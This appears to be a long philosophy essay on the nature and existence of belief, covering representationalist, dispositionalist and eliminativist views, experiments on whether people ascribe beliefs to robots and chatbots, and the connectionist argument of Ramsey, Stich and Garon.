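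Representationalists, of whom Jerry Fodor is the best known, think that when we talk about beliefs, we are talking about states inside the believer. For Fodor, to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion is to have an inner representation with that content, something like a sentence in a language of thought, and to use it in the way that makes it a belief rather than a hope or a fear. This offers an explanation of why people who believe that all scorpions are poisonous and that Henry's pet is a scorpion tend to believe that the pet is poisonous. A mental process combines the two stored sentences to produce a third. A dispositionalist can describe this tendency but has to explain it some other way.

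Some representationalists object that dispositionalism is unscientific because it ignores the mechanisms that psychologists study. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying those mechanisms, but he replies that the result will be a science of human beings, or of mammals. We also want to ask whether aliens and AI systems have beliefs, and he thinks it would be premature to exclude them just because they work differently. He also thinks that treating beliefs as stored items creates false puzzles, such as how many beliefs a person has.

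The three accounts give different verdicts on the body that the Martian steers. A representationalist can say that it lacks beliefs because it has no representations of its own that play the right role. Schwitzgebel would ask whether the body feels or thinks anything. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour seems committed to calling it a believer, unless the Martian counts as part of the system being interpreted. If Jackson and Pettit are right that the body has no beliefs, a purely behavioural account doesn't quite match the ordinary concept. If they are also right about speech and action, an account that requires a single inner cause for everything Heddy does doesn't quite match it either.

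According to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko reads the ordinary concept differently, and thinks ordinary people take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause behaviour. Posłajko adds that people may be wrong about this and still have beliefs, since they would only be mistaken about what kind of thing a belief is. One argument for his reading is that we say Heddy boarded up her windows because she believed a hurricane was coming. Schwitzgebel answers that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile, without supposing that fragility is something stored in the glass. He guesses that everyday thinking contains both ideas of belief and that philosophers can make it precise in more than one way. That seems right, and it means that truisms and cases alone may never be enough to decide between the three accounts.

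### What else a believer might need

Besides the role, various philosophers have proposed four further requirements: consciousness, a history of selection, rationality and contact with the world.

Schwitzgebel holds that conscious experience matters to belief. When we care what a friend thinks of a new boyfriend's dungarees, we care partly about her silent judgements, not only about what she will say or do. If she praised the dungarees aloud but winced inwardly, she would not be a clear case of someone who likes them. He expects people to disagree about whether a system with no experience has beliefs, and he concludes that such a system could be at best a borderline believer. But he has no strong objection to an account of belief that leaves experience out, and he suspects that insisting on experience may soon look old-fashioned.

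Ruth Millikan holds that a state must have the right kind of history to be a belief. Her argument, which Laurence and Margolis quote, begins from the fact that beliefs can be defective. A false belief has gone wrong, and nothing can go wrong unless it is supposed to do something. Millikan can't see how the present structure of a brain could determine what its states are supposed to do, so she appeals to their history. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and she explains the purposes of beliefs in a similar way.

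The best-known objection to this is Davidson's Swampman, a physical duplicate of a normal person, created by a freak accident. Intuitively, Swampman has the same beliefs as the person he duplicates, but on Millikan's theory he has none because he has no history. Millikan and David Papineau, who holds a similar view, accept this result. Papineau explains that they were offering a theory of what representation is, not an analysis of an everyday notion, so they were willing to reject the commonsense verdict. Dennett considers the example not worth discussing. Defenders of Millikan's theory don't claim that the ordinary concept of belief requires such a history.

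For Dennett and Davidson, a believer has to be fairly rational, because otherwise an interpreter would have no basis for attributing beliefs to it. Suppose that Heddy said a hurricane was coming, then that it wasn't, boarded up one window, sunbathed in front of another and drew no conclusions from anything. Attributing any particular belief about the weather to her wouldn't help us predict what she would do. Belief can't require perfect consistency, since no human being is perfectly consistent, so the question is how much irrationality it allows. Representationalists can allow more, because a sentence stored in Heddy's head stays there even if she uses it poorly.

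The requirement of contact with the world takes two forms, the first of which concerns the content of beliefs. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that when people there say "water" they are talking about their own liquid, because that is what they have dealt with. Fodor held that a mental representation is about water only if there is a lawful connection between water and the representation. Laurence and Margolis think the Twin Earth story is weak support for such theories, because many people don't share Putnam's intuition about it. They are more impressed by how little a person needs to know about something to have beliefs about it. Someone who thinks measles is a punishment from God can still have beliefs about measles, and a causal connection to the disease would explain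 how.

The other form is about action. Schwitzgebel notes that a behaviourist might say belief requires dispositions to act with a body in the world we share. On this view, a robot could have beliefs, but a program that only produces text could not, however sensible the text. A behaviourist who thinks linguistic behaviour is enough would disagree.

### Whether ordinary speakers agree

So far the judgements about cases have come mostly from philosophers. Jackson thinks that he can often generalise from his own reactions to everyone else's, and that teachers gather some evidence of other people's reactions whenever they put a case to a class. He supports polls where they are necessary. Stich and Weinberg doubt that a show of hands in class is good enough evidence. They argue that the students attend elite universities and have chosen to study philosophy, that the teacher plainly expects a certain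 answer, and that people who disagree tend not to say so in public.

They also doubt that people's judgements always rest on a theory. Some psychologists think that we classify things by comparing them with detailed examples we remember. Recent experience affects which examples come to mind and how close a match we require. Someone who had just spent an hour with a helpful chatbot might readily say that a software agent believes something. The next day, after reading about a chatbot's absurd mistake, they might refuse to say so, and no set of truisms would underlie both answers.

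Laurence and Margolis take a more moderate view, agreeing that people can classify things well without knowing any defining truths. People recognise birds by their flight and song, and often guess a stranger's sex from hair and clothes, though neither method follows from the meaning of a word. But on almost any theory of concepts, how people classify things is connected with what their concepts are about, so their reactions to cases are evidence about those concepts, though they can mislead. This weakens Lewis's claim that the platitudes define belief, but the platitudes are still useful as a first description of belief, which later discoveries may correct.

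Stich and Weinberg argue that philosophers' reactions may not be typical, citing a survey about knowledge that they carried out with Shaun Nichols. Participants read about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Participants had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that her car is American or "only believes" it. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, in which someone has good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true by luck. Most of them deny that it is knowledge. Among participants of European background, 74% answered "only believes". But 57% of those of East Asian background, and 61% of those of Indian or Pakistani background, answered "really knows".

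These figures became famous, but they are not a safe basis for conclusions about culture. Stich and Weinberg don't give the number of participants in each group, and later researchers who put the Buick question to new groups did not find the difference. We also can't learn much about belief from the survey, because both available answers imply that Bob believes that Jill drives an American car. Participants disagreed about whether he also knows it.

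Experiments on robots are more relevant to the question. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about an agent who knowingly risks causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot, depending on the participant, and the harm occurred only in some versions. Participants ascribed mental states to all three kinds of agent to a similar degree. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean this only metaphorically when the agent was a robot, so they let participants say that the robot "knew" in quotation marks rather than really knew, but on the whole participants didn't choose that option.

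Philosophers usually assume that whoever knows something also believes it, so people who literally ascribe knowledge to a robot seem committed to ascribing beliefs to it as well. Some of the earlier studies that Stuart and Kneer review deal with belief more directly. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle found that people mention beliefs and desires to explain surprising behaviour by both robots and humans, although they mention a robot's desires less often. Kneer found that people were as willing to say that a robot had lied as to say that a human had.

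By contrast, when Jaime Banks gave people standard psychological tests of how they ascribe mental states, they treated a robot and a human alike as long as the two behaved alike. But when she asked outright whether the robot had a mind, about 60% said no.

It is also hard to know what people mean by their words. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, argues that two people may say the same thing about a chatbot's consciousness when one is pretending and the other sincerely believes it. Remarks about a chatbot's beliefs could differ in the same way. Stuart and Kneer used their question about quotation marks to try to separate pretence from sincere belief, but few experiments include anything like it.

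In most experiments on chatbots, researchers ask people about thinking in general. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though below human adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots. People apparently find it easy to attribute thought to a system while attributing very little feeling to it. This is some evidence that the ordinary concept of belief doesn't require consciousness, but only if people count believing as a kind of thinking. However, the University of Waterloo reports that Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States and found that those who used ChatGPT more were more likely to regard it as conscious.

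If people judge by comparison with whatever examples come to mind, describing a chatbot differently should change their judgments. In Stone's experiment, participants who read a news story describing language models in human terms gave the same ratings as those who read one describing them as computation. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) does report the effect named in its title, from a preregistered experiment in which some of the 470 participants watched one of three short videos about language models. Even when a description has an effect, it may change what people think chatbots are like rather than what they count as a mind.

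Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked a more direct question in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, a pilot study of 66 Swedish speakers. Participants chose the statement that best matched their view of whether robots have genuine thoughts and intentions, and then of whether robots, including future ones, could have them in principle.

| Thoughts and intentions | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
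|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| No | 71.2% | 51.5% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |

The participants then considered fifteen claims about minds, such as that thinking requires a nervous system, and again answered the question about robots in principle. Few changed their answer. The sample was small and far from representative, and the question did not mention belief, so the percentages don't show how many people think a robot can believe something.

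Those who said no tended to explain that robots only follow programs, or that they lack consciousness or a biological basis. Several said that a robot could simulate thinking, but only through a process fundamentally different from the human one. Some who said yes wrote that it depended on how one defines thinking. So when asked directly, ordinary speakers raise some of the same disputed requirements as philosophers, even though in other experiments people explain a robot's behavior by attributing beliefs to it.

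## The argument that human beings have no beliefs, and the replies

The researchers who ran these experiments assumed, without testing it, that human beings have beliefs. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) questions this assumption in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He argues that everyday talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a radically false theory, and he expects a completed neuroscience to replace it.

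### A theory with a poor record

Churchland first has to show that folk psychology is a theory at all. He does this by comparing its generalisations with the laws of physics, as in this pair, slightly simplified:

- If x has a mass of m, and a net force of f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.
- If x believes that p, and x believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, x believes that q.

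The first law depends on a relation between numbers, since the acceleration is one number divided by another, while the second depends on a relation between propositions, since q follows from the other two. Heddy's neighbours use the second law when they work out that she won't expect a ferry tomorrow. Churchland finds the likeness between the laws so plain that he wonders why philosophers didn't notice it until the late twentieth century.

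If beliefs are unobserved causes in a theory, then even when Heddy reports her own beliefs, she is applying a theory she learned as a child to whatever is going on inside her. So our sense that we can just tell we have beliefs doesn't show that we do. People once thought they could see the heavens turning around them every day, and they were wrong.

Churchland grants that we predict each other remarkably well with this theory, but argues that it explains almost nothing about mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence or the function of sleep. It also doesn't explain how someone runs to catch a fly ball or hits a moving car with a snowball, how the brain constructs a three-dimensional scene from two slightly different flat images, or how we retrieve memories so quickly. It has particular trouble with learning. If learning consists of storing and rearranging beliefs,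 the theory can't explain how a baby learns to do that, because the baby would already need the ability.

Churchland also thinks that folk psychology has hardly advanced. People once attributed anger to the wind, jealousy to the moon and generosity to rivers. Over two or three thousand years, they have come to apply the theory only to human beings and the higher animals. Churchland argues that even in these cases we explain behaviour scarcely better than Sophocles did.

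Folk psychology's isolation from the rest of science troubles Paul Churchland most. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together into one account of what human beings are and how they move and perceive. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account so far, and he sees little sign that they will get one. He compares folk psychology to alchemy at the time when chemistry was taking shape.

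Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from whatever burned, and heat by caloric, a fluid supposed to flow from hot things into cold ones. Later scientists found nothing they could sensibly identify with either, and we now say that neither exists. Churchland claims only that there is a serious possibility that beliefs don't exist either, and he doesn't rule out that neuroscientists will vindicate folk psychology.

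He illustrates the possibility with a story, though he admits he has no evidence for it. In it, neuroscientists learn to describe a brain's state as a solid shape in four or five dimensions, with laws for how such shapes move and interact. When Heddy says that a hurricane is coming, her sentence is a one-dimensional projection of the shape, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a hand. It carries some information about her brain, which is why her neighbours find it useful, but it leaves out most of what determines what she will do next. In this story, no state of her brain obeys the laws her neighbours assume when they talk about her beliefs.

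Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Few people ever tried to explain a catch by the fielder's beliefs, so folk psychology's failure to explain one counts little against it. Churchland himself says that such failures show the theory to be superficial, but not yet false. The charge that folk psychology has stagnated has become harder to defend. Stephen Stich, in *Replies to Critics*, points out that psychologists studying biases in judgement have discovered startling things about how people form beliefs, and that research on how children come to understand minds relies heavily on the concepts of belief and desire.

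Eliminativists are not persuaded. Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, says that even behavioural economists' attempts to improve the theory in the laboratory have not made its predictions more precise. He thinks it works best for a few people close by over a short time, and gets worse as the people become more numerous or more distant. But weather forecasts also get worse over longer times and distances, and nobody takes that as evidence that clouds don't exist. The theory's poor fit with neuroscience is the more serious objection.

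### Comparing other people with ourselves

Stich was once an eliminativist too, but for a different reason. While Churchland asks whether anything in the brain matches the folk theory, Stich (1983), in "Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief", a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, looks at how we attribute beliefs to people.

Stich's best-known example is Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she was shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901, and she talked about it for decades. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not what an assassination was, whether McKinley was alive, or what dying meant. Almost everyone Stich asked denied that she still believed McKinley was assassinated.

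Suppose Mrs. T had lost only memories and her reasoning was intact. The state behind her answer would then have kept all its causal powers. If her other memories had been restored, it would have combined with them as before and led her to conclude that McKinley was dead. A scientist who classified states by their causal powers would therefore group it with the belief she had in 1901. We don't, because her other beliefs have become too unlike ours.

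Less extreme cases show the same thing. When Stich's eight-year-old son announced that E = mc², Stich was inclined to think the boy's belief was radically different from a physicist's, although both would use the same sentence. Scientists of the distant future might have a theory of hydrogen that is nothing like ours and still say, as we do, that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen. Stich finds that most people want to answer both yes and no when asked whether those scientists believe what we believe.

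He concluded that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we compare them with ourselves. We say that Heddy believes a hurricane is coming if her state is similar enough to the one we would express by saying "A hurricane is coming." How similar it must be depends on the occasion. A quiz master may accept that the boy believes that E = mc², while a physics examiner who questioned him for five minutes would probably say he had only learned to repeat it.

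Ascriptions of belief are vague and depend on the context and on who makes them. They also group very different things together, since we may ascribe the same belief to Einstein, someone with brain damage and a dog. Stich argued that a science of behaviour needs a classification without these features, and so has no use for beliefs as we ordinarily describe them.

Even if Stich was right, it wouldn't follow that there are no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares belief to the category of weeds. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants, and the word covers many unrelated species, so botanists don't use it, but gardens still contain weeds. Stich's later article *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992) distinguishes the claim that beliefs will play no part in mature cognitive science from the stronger claim that they do not exist. His evidence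 about Mrs. T bears on the first claim.

Stich came to doubt that one as well. He recalls assuming, when he wrote the book, that all serious psychology would gradually turn into theories of computation, and it hasn't. Several branches that apparently make free use of beliefs are now flourishing, which he finds puzzling if ascriptions of belief are as unruly as he said. Borrowing from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, he suggests that scientists often work with a simple model that only loosely resembles the real thing, and that some vagueness about the resemblance helps them. He has also lost confidence in his method, which was to consult his own intuitions and those of a handful of colleagues and graduate students.

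### States that do what beliefs do

In their defence of folk psychology, Jackson and Pettit use their account of the folk role to answer Churchland's complaint about neuroscience. If a belief is whatever fills that role, then saying that Heddy has a belief is a purely functional claim about what her states do, and her neighbours can have good evidence for it without looking inside her head.

One reply uses the example of a pocket calculator. If someone presses 7, the plus sign, 5 and the equals sign, and the display shows 12, the calculator must have kept the 7 somewhere while the 5 was being entered. We can know this without understanding electronics. An engineer who opens the case might find that one component holds the number or that a dozen share the work. Either way, she will have learned how the calculator stores numbers, and it would be strange for her to conclude that it doesn't store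 them.

Phlogiston was different because its proponents claimed that burning things give off a particular substance, and later chemists could check what burning things give off and take in. Heddy's neighbours have no comparable opinion about what is in her head, so neuroscience is unlikely to overturn what they say about her. Most of its discoveries will concern how her brain does things they already know it does.

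Churchland could reply that the functional description should at least correspond to the neuroscientific one. Jackson and Pettit don't think it must, and they compare it, for example, to the relation between altitude and climate. High ground is generally colder, and people knew this long before anyone could explain it. A physicist's account of one frosty night on a mountain might include only air pressure, radiation and the movement of molecules, without altitude as a separate cause. Altitude still affects the climate, even though it leaves most of the weather unexplained on its own.

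Jackson and Pettit also imagine a "super kinetic" theory of gases, which explains what a gas does in terms of its individual molecules and offers no neat reduction of temperature. A physicist with this theory could predict where every molecule will go without using the word "temperature" or anything that corresponds to it. But gases would still have temperatures, because the facts about the molecules would determine which of two gases was hotter, even if no single term in the theory marked the difference. In the same way, the facts about Heddy's neurons could determine that she believes a hurricane is coming, even if neuroscientists had no category that matched the belief. A physicalist can accept that people have beliefs as long as physical facts determine them in this way.

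### Whether the reply asks too little of belief

Churchland anticipated a defence of this kind nine years earlier. He thought that it would save any theory, however bad, and called it "a smokescreen for the preservation of error and confusion". Some alchemists held that spirits gave each substance its character, and that the spirit they called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Suppose that a stubborn alchemist, confronted with modern chemistry, says that being "ensouled by mercury" is just a functional state. Anything that reflects light, melts when heated, and so on is in that state, whatever it is made of. Chemists could then discover how various materials come to be in the state, but they couldn't show that nothing is in it. One could rescue phlogiston by the same trick.

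The alchemist's defence fails for a reason that Jackson would accept. If "ensouled by mercury" meant only that something shines and melts, we would have no reason to deny that iron is ensouled by mercury. We deny it because alchemists meant much more, including a spirit that a skilled practitioner could plant in matter and bring to maturity. The defence keeps the phrase but drops most of its meaning. Defining belief as whatever makes people say "I believe" makes the existence of belief easy to defend in the same way.

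Jackson and Pettit's reply therefore depends on their account of what people mean by "belief". If ordinary speakers are committed to something beyond the role, as alchemists were committed to spirits, then people could have states that fill the role and still lack beliefs. The evidence about ordinary speakers is patchy, but it doesn't suggest that they hold any detailed view about how the brain is organised.

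Rosenberg's argument suggests that the extra commitment might be that beliefs are about something. Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, whose firing varies with a rat's position, direction and speed. They can work out where the rat is and predict which path it will take from the order and strength of the firing alone. According to Rosenberg, these processes "do exactly what beliefs do for the subject, without being anything like beliefs", because they are not about anything. Rat and human brains are built from similar parts, so he concludes that human beings have no beliefs either.

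If the cells do exactly what beliefs do, a functionalist will say that Rosenberg's rat has beliefs. Rosenberg would answer that folk psychology requires more. On the folk view, Heddy's belief about boards combines with her desire to save the house because of what the two states are about, but brain cells affect each other only through the timing and strength of their signals.

But something similar is true of the calculator. Its parts respond to voltages and have no understanding of arithmetic, yet it displayed 12 because it had stored a 7. If it had stored an 8, it would have displayed 13. The voltages explain how the stored number makes a difference. Likewise, the timing of signals may explain how it makes a difference that Heddy's state is about a hurricane rather than, say, a parade. Rosenberg needs to show that ordinary speakers rule out any such mechanism, and describing how the mechanism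 works doesn't show that. He also needs much more argument to get from a rat's sense of where it is to a person's belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey.

Churchland also has a deeper objection. He agrees that the right account of the mind may turn out to be functional, but he denies that it will resemble the folk account. The functional states that govern Heddy's behaviour may not match anything her neighbours would call a belief or a desire. Calling the folk role functional doesn't show that anything fills it, just as insisting that a calculator stores numbers would be no use if it usually gave the wrong answers.

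The reply therefore depends on how well the folk account works. If Heddy tells her sister on the phone that she will be on the noon train on Friday, her sister can predict roughly where Heddy will be then, out of all the places she could be, without knowing anything about her brain. Churchland suspects that folk psychology seems successful partly because we apply it selectively and force the facts to fit. He thinks that alchemists similarly owed their results to skills learned from a master, and little to their theory. This explanation is hard to believe in the train case, because the sister need never have met anyone in Heddy's situation, and she makes her prediction from what Heddy wants and what Heddy believes about the timetable. Rosenberg himself calls the theory's local success unrivalled.

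The reply sets a lower standard for belief than Churchland does, since it doesn't require laws that match those of neuroscience, but humans could still fail to meet it. Nothing in us would fill the role of belief if what people said about their surroundings never had anything to do with how they acted, or if a Martian were steering every human body. The success of everyday prediction is strong evidence against both possibilities. Anyone who defends human belief in this way, however, cannot consistently deny that a software agent has beliefs merely because it has no neurons, or because engineers can describe everything it does without mentioning beliefs.

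### The charge of self-refutation

Many people's first reaction to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. If there are no beliefs, then Churchland doesn't believe that there are none, so what is he doing when he says so? The philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar objection in 1925. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that anyone who thinks we are mistaken about having mental states must admit that there are mistaken judgements, which are themselves mental states.

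Churchland sets out a careful version of the charge:

1. A statement is only a meaningless string of noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate.
2. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions.
3. So if eliminativism is true, the statement of it is meaningless, and a meaningless statement can't be true.

He replies that the first premise comes from a theory of meaning that takes folk psychology for granted. If that theory conflicts with eliminativism, an eliminativist can just as well give up the theory of meaning. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones because they contained a vital spirit. One of them might have argued that anybody who denies the existence of vital spirit refutes himself, since if he were right he would have no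 vital spirit and would therefore be dead, and the dead make no meaningful statements. Nobody today would accept this argument, because it assumes the theory of life that the person denying vital spirit rejects.

This seems to answer the charge as a matter of logic. The idea of a world without beliefs isn't contradictory, since the Earth presumably had none before there were any animals. The difficulty is how anyone could assert that there are no beliefs, and an eliminativist will say that asserting something doesn't require beliefs.

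If asserting something doesn't require believing it, eliminativists have to explain what it does require. The critics of vital spirit could eventually point to a better account of life. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, whom Rosenberg quotes, argues that eliminativists face a more awkward task. If they reject beliefs because nothing can have content, the same reasoning applies to sentences, and without content the sentence "There are no beliefs" can't be true.

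Rosenberg accepts that this follows and tries to do without content altogether. He relies on Brian Skyrms, who used mathematics and computer simulations to show that selection alone can lead simple creatures to coordinate their behavior with signals, without thinking about them. Rosenberg treats human language as a far more elaborate instrument of the same kind. In his view, speakers say "That's true" because it helps them work together, and the words need not name any property that sentences have. He admits that this calls for revisions so demanding that only confidence in neuroscience makes them worth attempting.

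Rosenberg defends a stronger claim than an eliminativist needs to. Someone could deny that Heddy has beliefs but accept that her sentences, or some other states of her brain, have content. In Churchland's story about the solid shapes, sentences still carry information about the speaker. The charge of self-refutation is most troublesome for those who reject content everywhere. Even they can answer it if their new account of language succeeds, but so far they have little more than a sketch of one.

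### Impetus and momentum

Even if Churchland is right that the folk theory of belief contains large mistakes, it might be a bad theory of something real. To conclude that there are no beliefs, we need to know how wrong a theory can be before its words stop referring to anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two clear cases from history. Scientists changed their minds drastically about light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but they never decided that there was no light. Doctors did decide that there were no demons, because they found nothing behind the strange behaviour that they could sensibly call a demon.

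Impetus is harder to classify. In the fourteenth century, Jean Buridan explained why a stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand. The thrower puts something into the stone, called impetus, which pushes it along until the air and the stone's weight overcome it. He held that there is more impetus the more matter the stone contains and the faster it moves. In Newtonian physics, a moving body has a momentum, p, which equals its mass times its velocity:

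p = mv

Impetus and momentum are strikingly alike. But Buridan thought that impetus keeps a thrown stone moving, while in Newton's physics a body with no net force on it continues in a straight line without anything to keep it moving. Was Buridan talking about momentum and mistaken about what it does, or was he talking about something that doesn't exist? Most people would say that impetus doesn't exist, but someone who called momentum "impetus, properly understood" would not obviously be making an error about physics.

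The example also shows that a false theory can be useful. Stich reports that psychologists have found many people today still judge how objects will move by principles closer to impetus theory than to Newton's, yet these people manage to cross roads and throw balls. He infers that people might also get along with a seriously mistaken psychology. The success of folk psychology is good evidence that something in us behaves roughly as the theory implies, but it doesn't guarantee that the theory describes that thing correctly.

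### What "belief" refers to

Philosophers have two well-known accounts of how a word like "impetus" or "belief" gets its reference. On a description theory, the word refers to whatever has all or most of the properties ascribed to it by the theory containing the word. Lewis's definition of belief by its role works this way. On a causal-historical theory, the word refers to the kind of thing that speakers were in contact with when they introduced the word, and later speakers inherit that reference even if nearly everything they think about that kind is wrong.

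One of the best-known arguments for the second account is Saul Kripke's. In his example, someone has heard only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he discovered the incompleteness theorem. The real discoverer was an unknown man called Schmidt, whose work was credited to Gödel by mistake. A simple description theory implies that this person has been talking about Schmidt whenever he says "Gödel", which most philosophers find incredible.

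Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics* explains that Stich's early argument tacitly assumed a description theory of reference, under which "belief" refers to nothing if most of what we say about beliefs is false. William Lycan, who is willing to give up large parts of the folk theory, prefers a causal-historical account. He thinks "belief" refers vaguely to some natural kind of information-bearing state, which psychologists will one day describe properly.

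Stich found that each account, in its simple form, makes the dispute too easy to settle. If any mistake in the theory means that the word "belief" refers to nothing, then eliminativism is true, but the same reasoning would eliminate almost everything else. Scientists will surely correct every present theory in some respect over the next century, so nothing we now believe in would exist. On Lycan's account, it is hard to see what could show that there are no beliefs. One might even say that phlogiston exists, since it is what we now call oxygen and earlier chemists were just wrong about many things.

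Stich first looked for a theory of reference somewhere between the two. He later decided that this was a mistake, because such theories are easy to invent and he could find no fact that would make one of them right. Perhaps ordinary speakers have one notion of reference, while linguists, historians and psychologists each need another. "Belief" may refer to something on some of these notions and to nothing on others. In that case, "There are no beliefs" has no definite truth value until somebody says which notion they mean. Stich developed this conclusion in his book *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996).

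Two years later, Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, gave a shorter argument for a similar result. They spell out the steps that an eliminativist has to take:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" is one of its terms.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. The central terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
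6. So there are no beliefs.

The fifth step seems too obvious to need defending, and Bishop and Stich agree that any relation between words and things must satisfy it to count as reference. But the third step relies on one particular account of that relation. An eliminativist therefore has to show that the relation this account describes satisfies the fifth step, and as far as Bishop and Stich know, nobody has tried. Lycan's argument that there are beliefs has the same gap. He assumes that "belief" refers to whatever kind of state has the right causal history, and concludes that any such state is a belief.

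It follows that pointing out errors in folk psychology, however many, can't by itself show that there are no beliefs, though it doesn't follow that there are any. Stich and other philosophers have raised the related worry that intuitions about cases like Gödel's vary between cultures, and that nobody is therefore entitled to base an argument on a theory of reference supported by such intuitions. Pinder (2016) takes Churchland's argument as an example and thinks that one might still be able to justify assuming a theory of reference.

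Jackson gives a different answer in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* (2009). As Stich describes it, Jackson thinks arguments from reference can stand if they use the right account of reference, the one that interests us when we ask what exists. This fits what Jackson says about defining the subject. A relation that connects the word "belief" with something quite unlike what people had in mind may be useful to a historian of language, but it doesn't settle whether there are any beliefs.

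Jackson's answer doesn't settle exactly how much error is too much, and perhaps nothing could. Once we have said that the quantity Buridan called impetus depends on mass and speed and doesn't push anything, it matters little whether we say that he was wrong about momentum or that there is no impetus. Belief may turn out to be similar. Suppose neuroscientists learned that Heddy's beliefs have no separate locations in her brain, but that she still draws conclusions, acts and speaks much as her neighbours expect. Belief would then be much like light, which exists although people were wrong about what it is. If they learned instead that what she says about the weather has nothing to do with what she does about it, belief would be more like demons, which don't exist. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon have argued that finding no separate beliefs in the brain would be enough to eliminate belief,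 because they think the folk theory requires beliefs to be separate items.

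## What neural networks and later psychology show about human belief

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that in everyday talk we take for granted that people can gain and lose beliefs one at a time. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else.

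They call the assumption propositional modularity. On this assumption, beliefs are separate states, each with its own content and each able to cause other beliefs and behaviour. Separate beliefs may still depend on one another. For example, someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators couldn't believe that the car keys were in the refrigerator. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds a small correction, that a person who forgets having unplugged the phone must also forget having unplugged something. But she accepts that everyday practice is committed to something like propositional modularity.

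The part about causes matters most for the argument. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying. Ramsey and colleagues say we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used. He may have known about the hotel for weeks without using that belief in this inference.

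Many older psychological models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "Cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a given search reached it.

### Sixteen propositions in a small network

Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network to show that a memory need not work like this. They gave it sixteen simple propositions, ten true and six false, each coded as a string of sixteen digits. The first eight digits stood for an animal and the last eight for something it might have. "Dogs have fur" was

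11000011 00001111

and "Cats have fur" was

11001100 00001111

The network had sixteen input units, one for each digit, four hidden units and one output unit. The hidden and output units added up their weighted inputs, as the units in a language model do, and each also added a bias, a number that did not depend on the input. A training algorithm adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition in the training set and below 0.1 for every false one, such as "Fish have fleas". The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

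If every unit in this network connects to every unit in the next layer, the network's whole memory consists of 68 weights and five biases. Many of these numbers affect every answer, and each carries information about many propositions. Nobody can point to a part that stores the fact that dogs have fur, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether such a part helped produce a particular answer.

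They then trained another network on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra fact would have added a node. The weights of these two networks differed throughout, and none of the differences corresponded to the added fact. The comparison may exaggerate the point, since two training runs can end with different weights even on the same facts. A fairer test would have been to teach the original network the new fact and see how much its weights changed.

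The argument from these networks to eliminativism runs as follows:

1. Folk psychology says that beliefs are separate states with content, which act as causes on some occasions and not on others.
2. In a network of this kind, no separate state represents any one proposition.
3. So nothing in it could be the cause of one answer and idle during another, in the way that a belief can.
4. If human memory works like this, nothing in human beings is what folk psychology calls a belief.
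5. When a better theory contains nothing that resembles what the old theory described, we conclude that the old theory described nothing real, as happened with caloric.
6. So if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues don't argue that human memory works like this. They even expect some critics of neural networks to welcome the argument, because anyone who is certain that people have beliefs can use it to conclude that the networks are a poor model of people. They also grant that deciding whether two theories are different enough for step 5 is a judgement call.

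The argument applies only to networks that spread their information widely, have hidden units that don't individually stand for anything, and are offered by researchers as a theory of how people think. A researcher might instead offer such a network only as a description of the machinery on which some more orderly process runs, in which case the network wouldn't compete with folk psychology.

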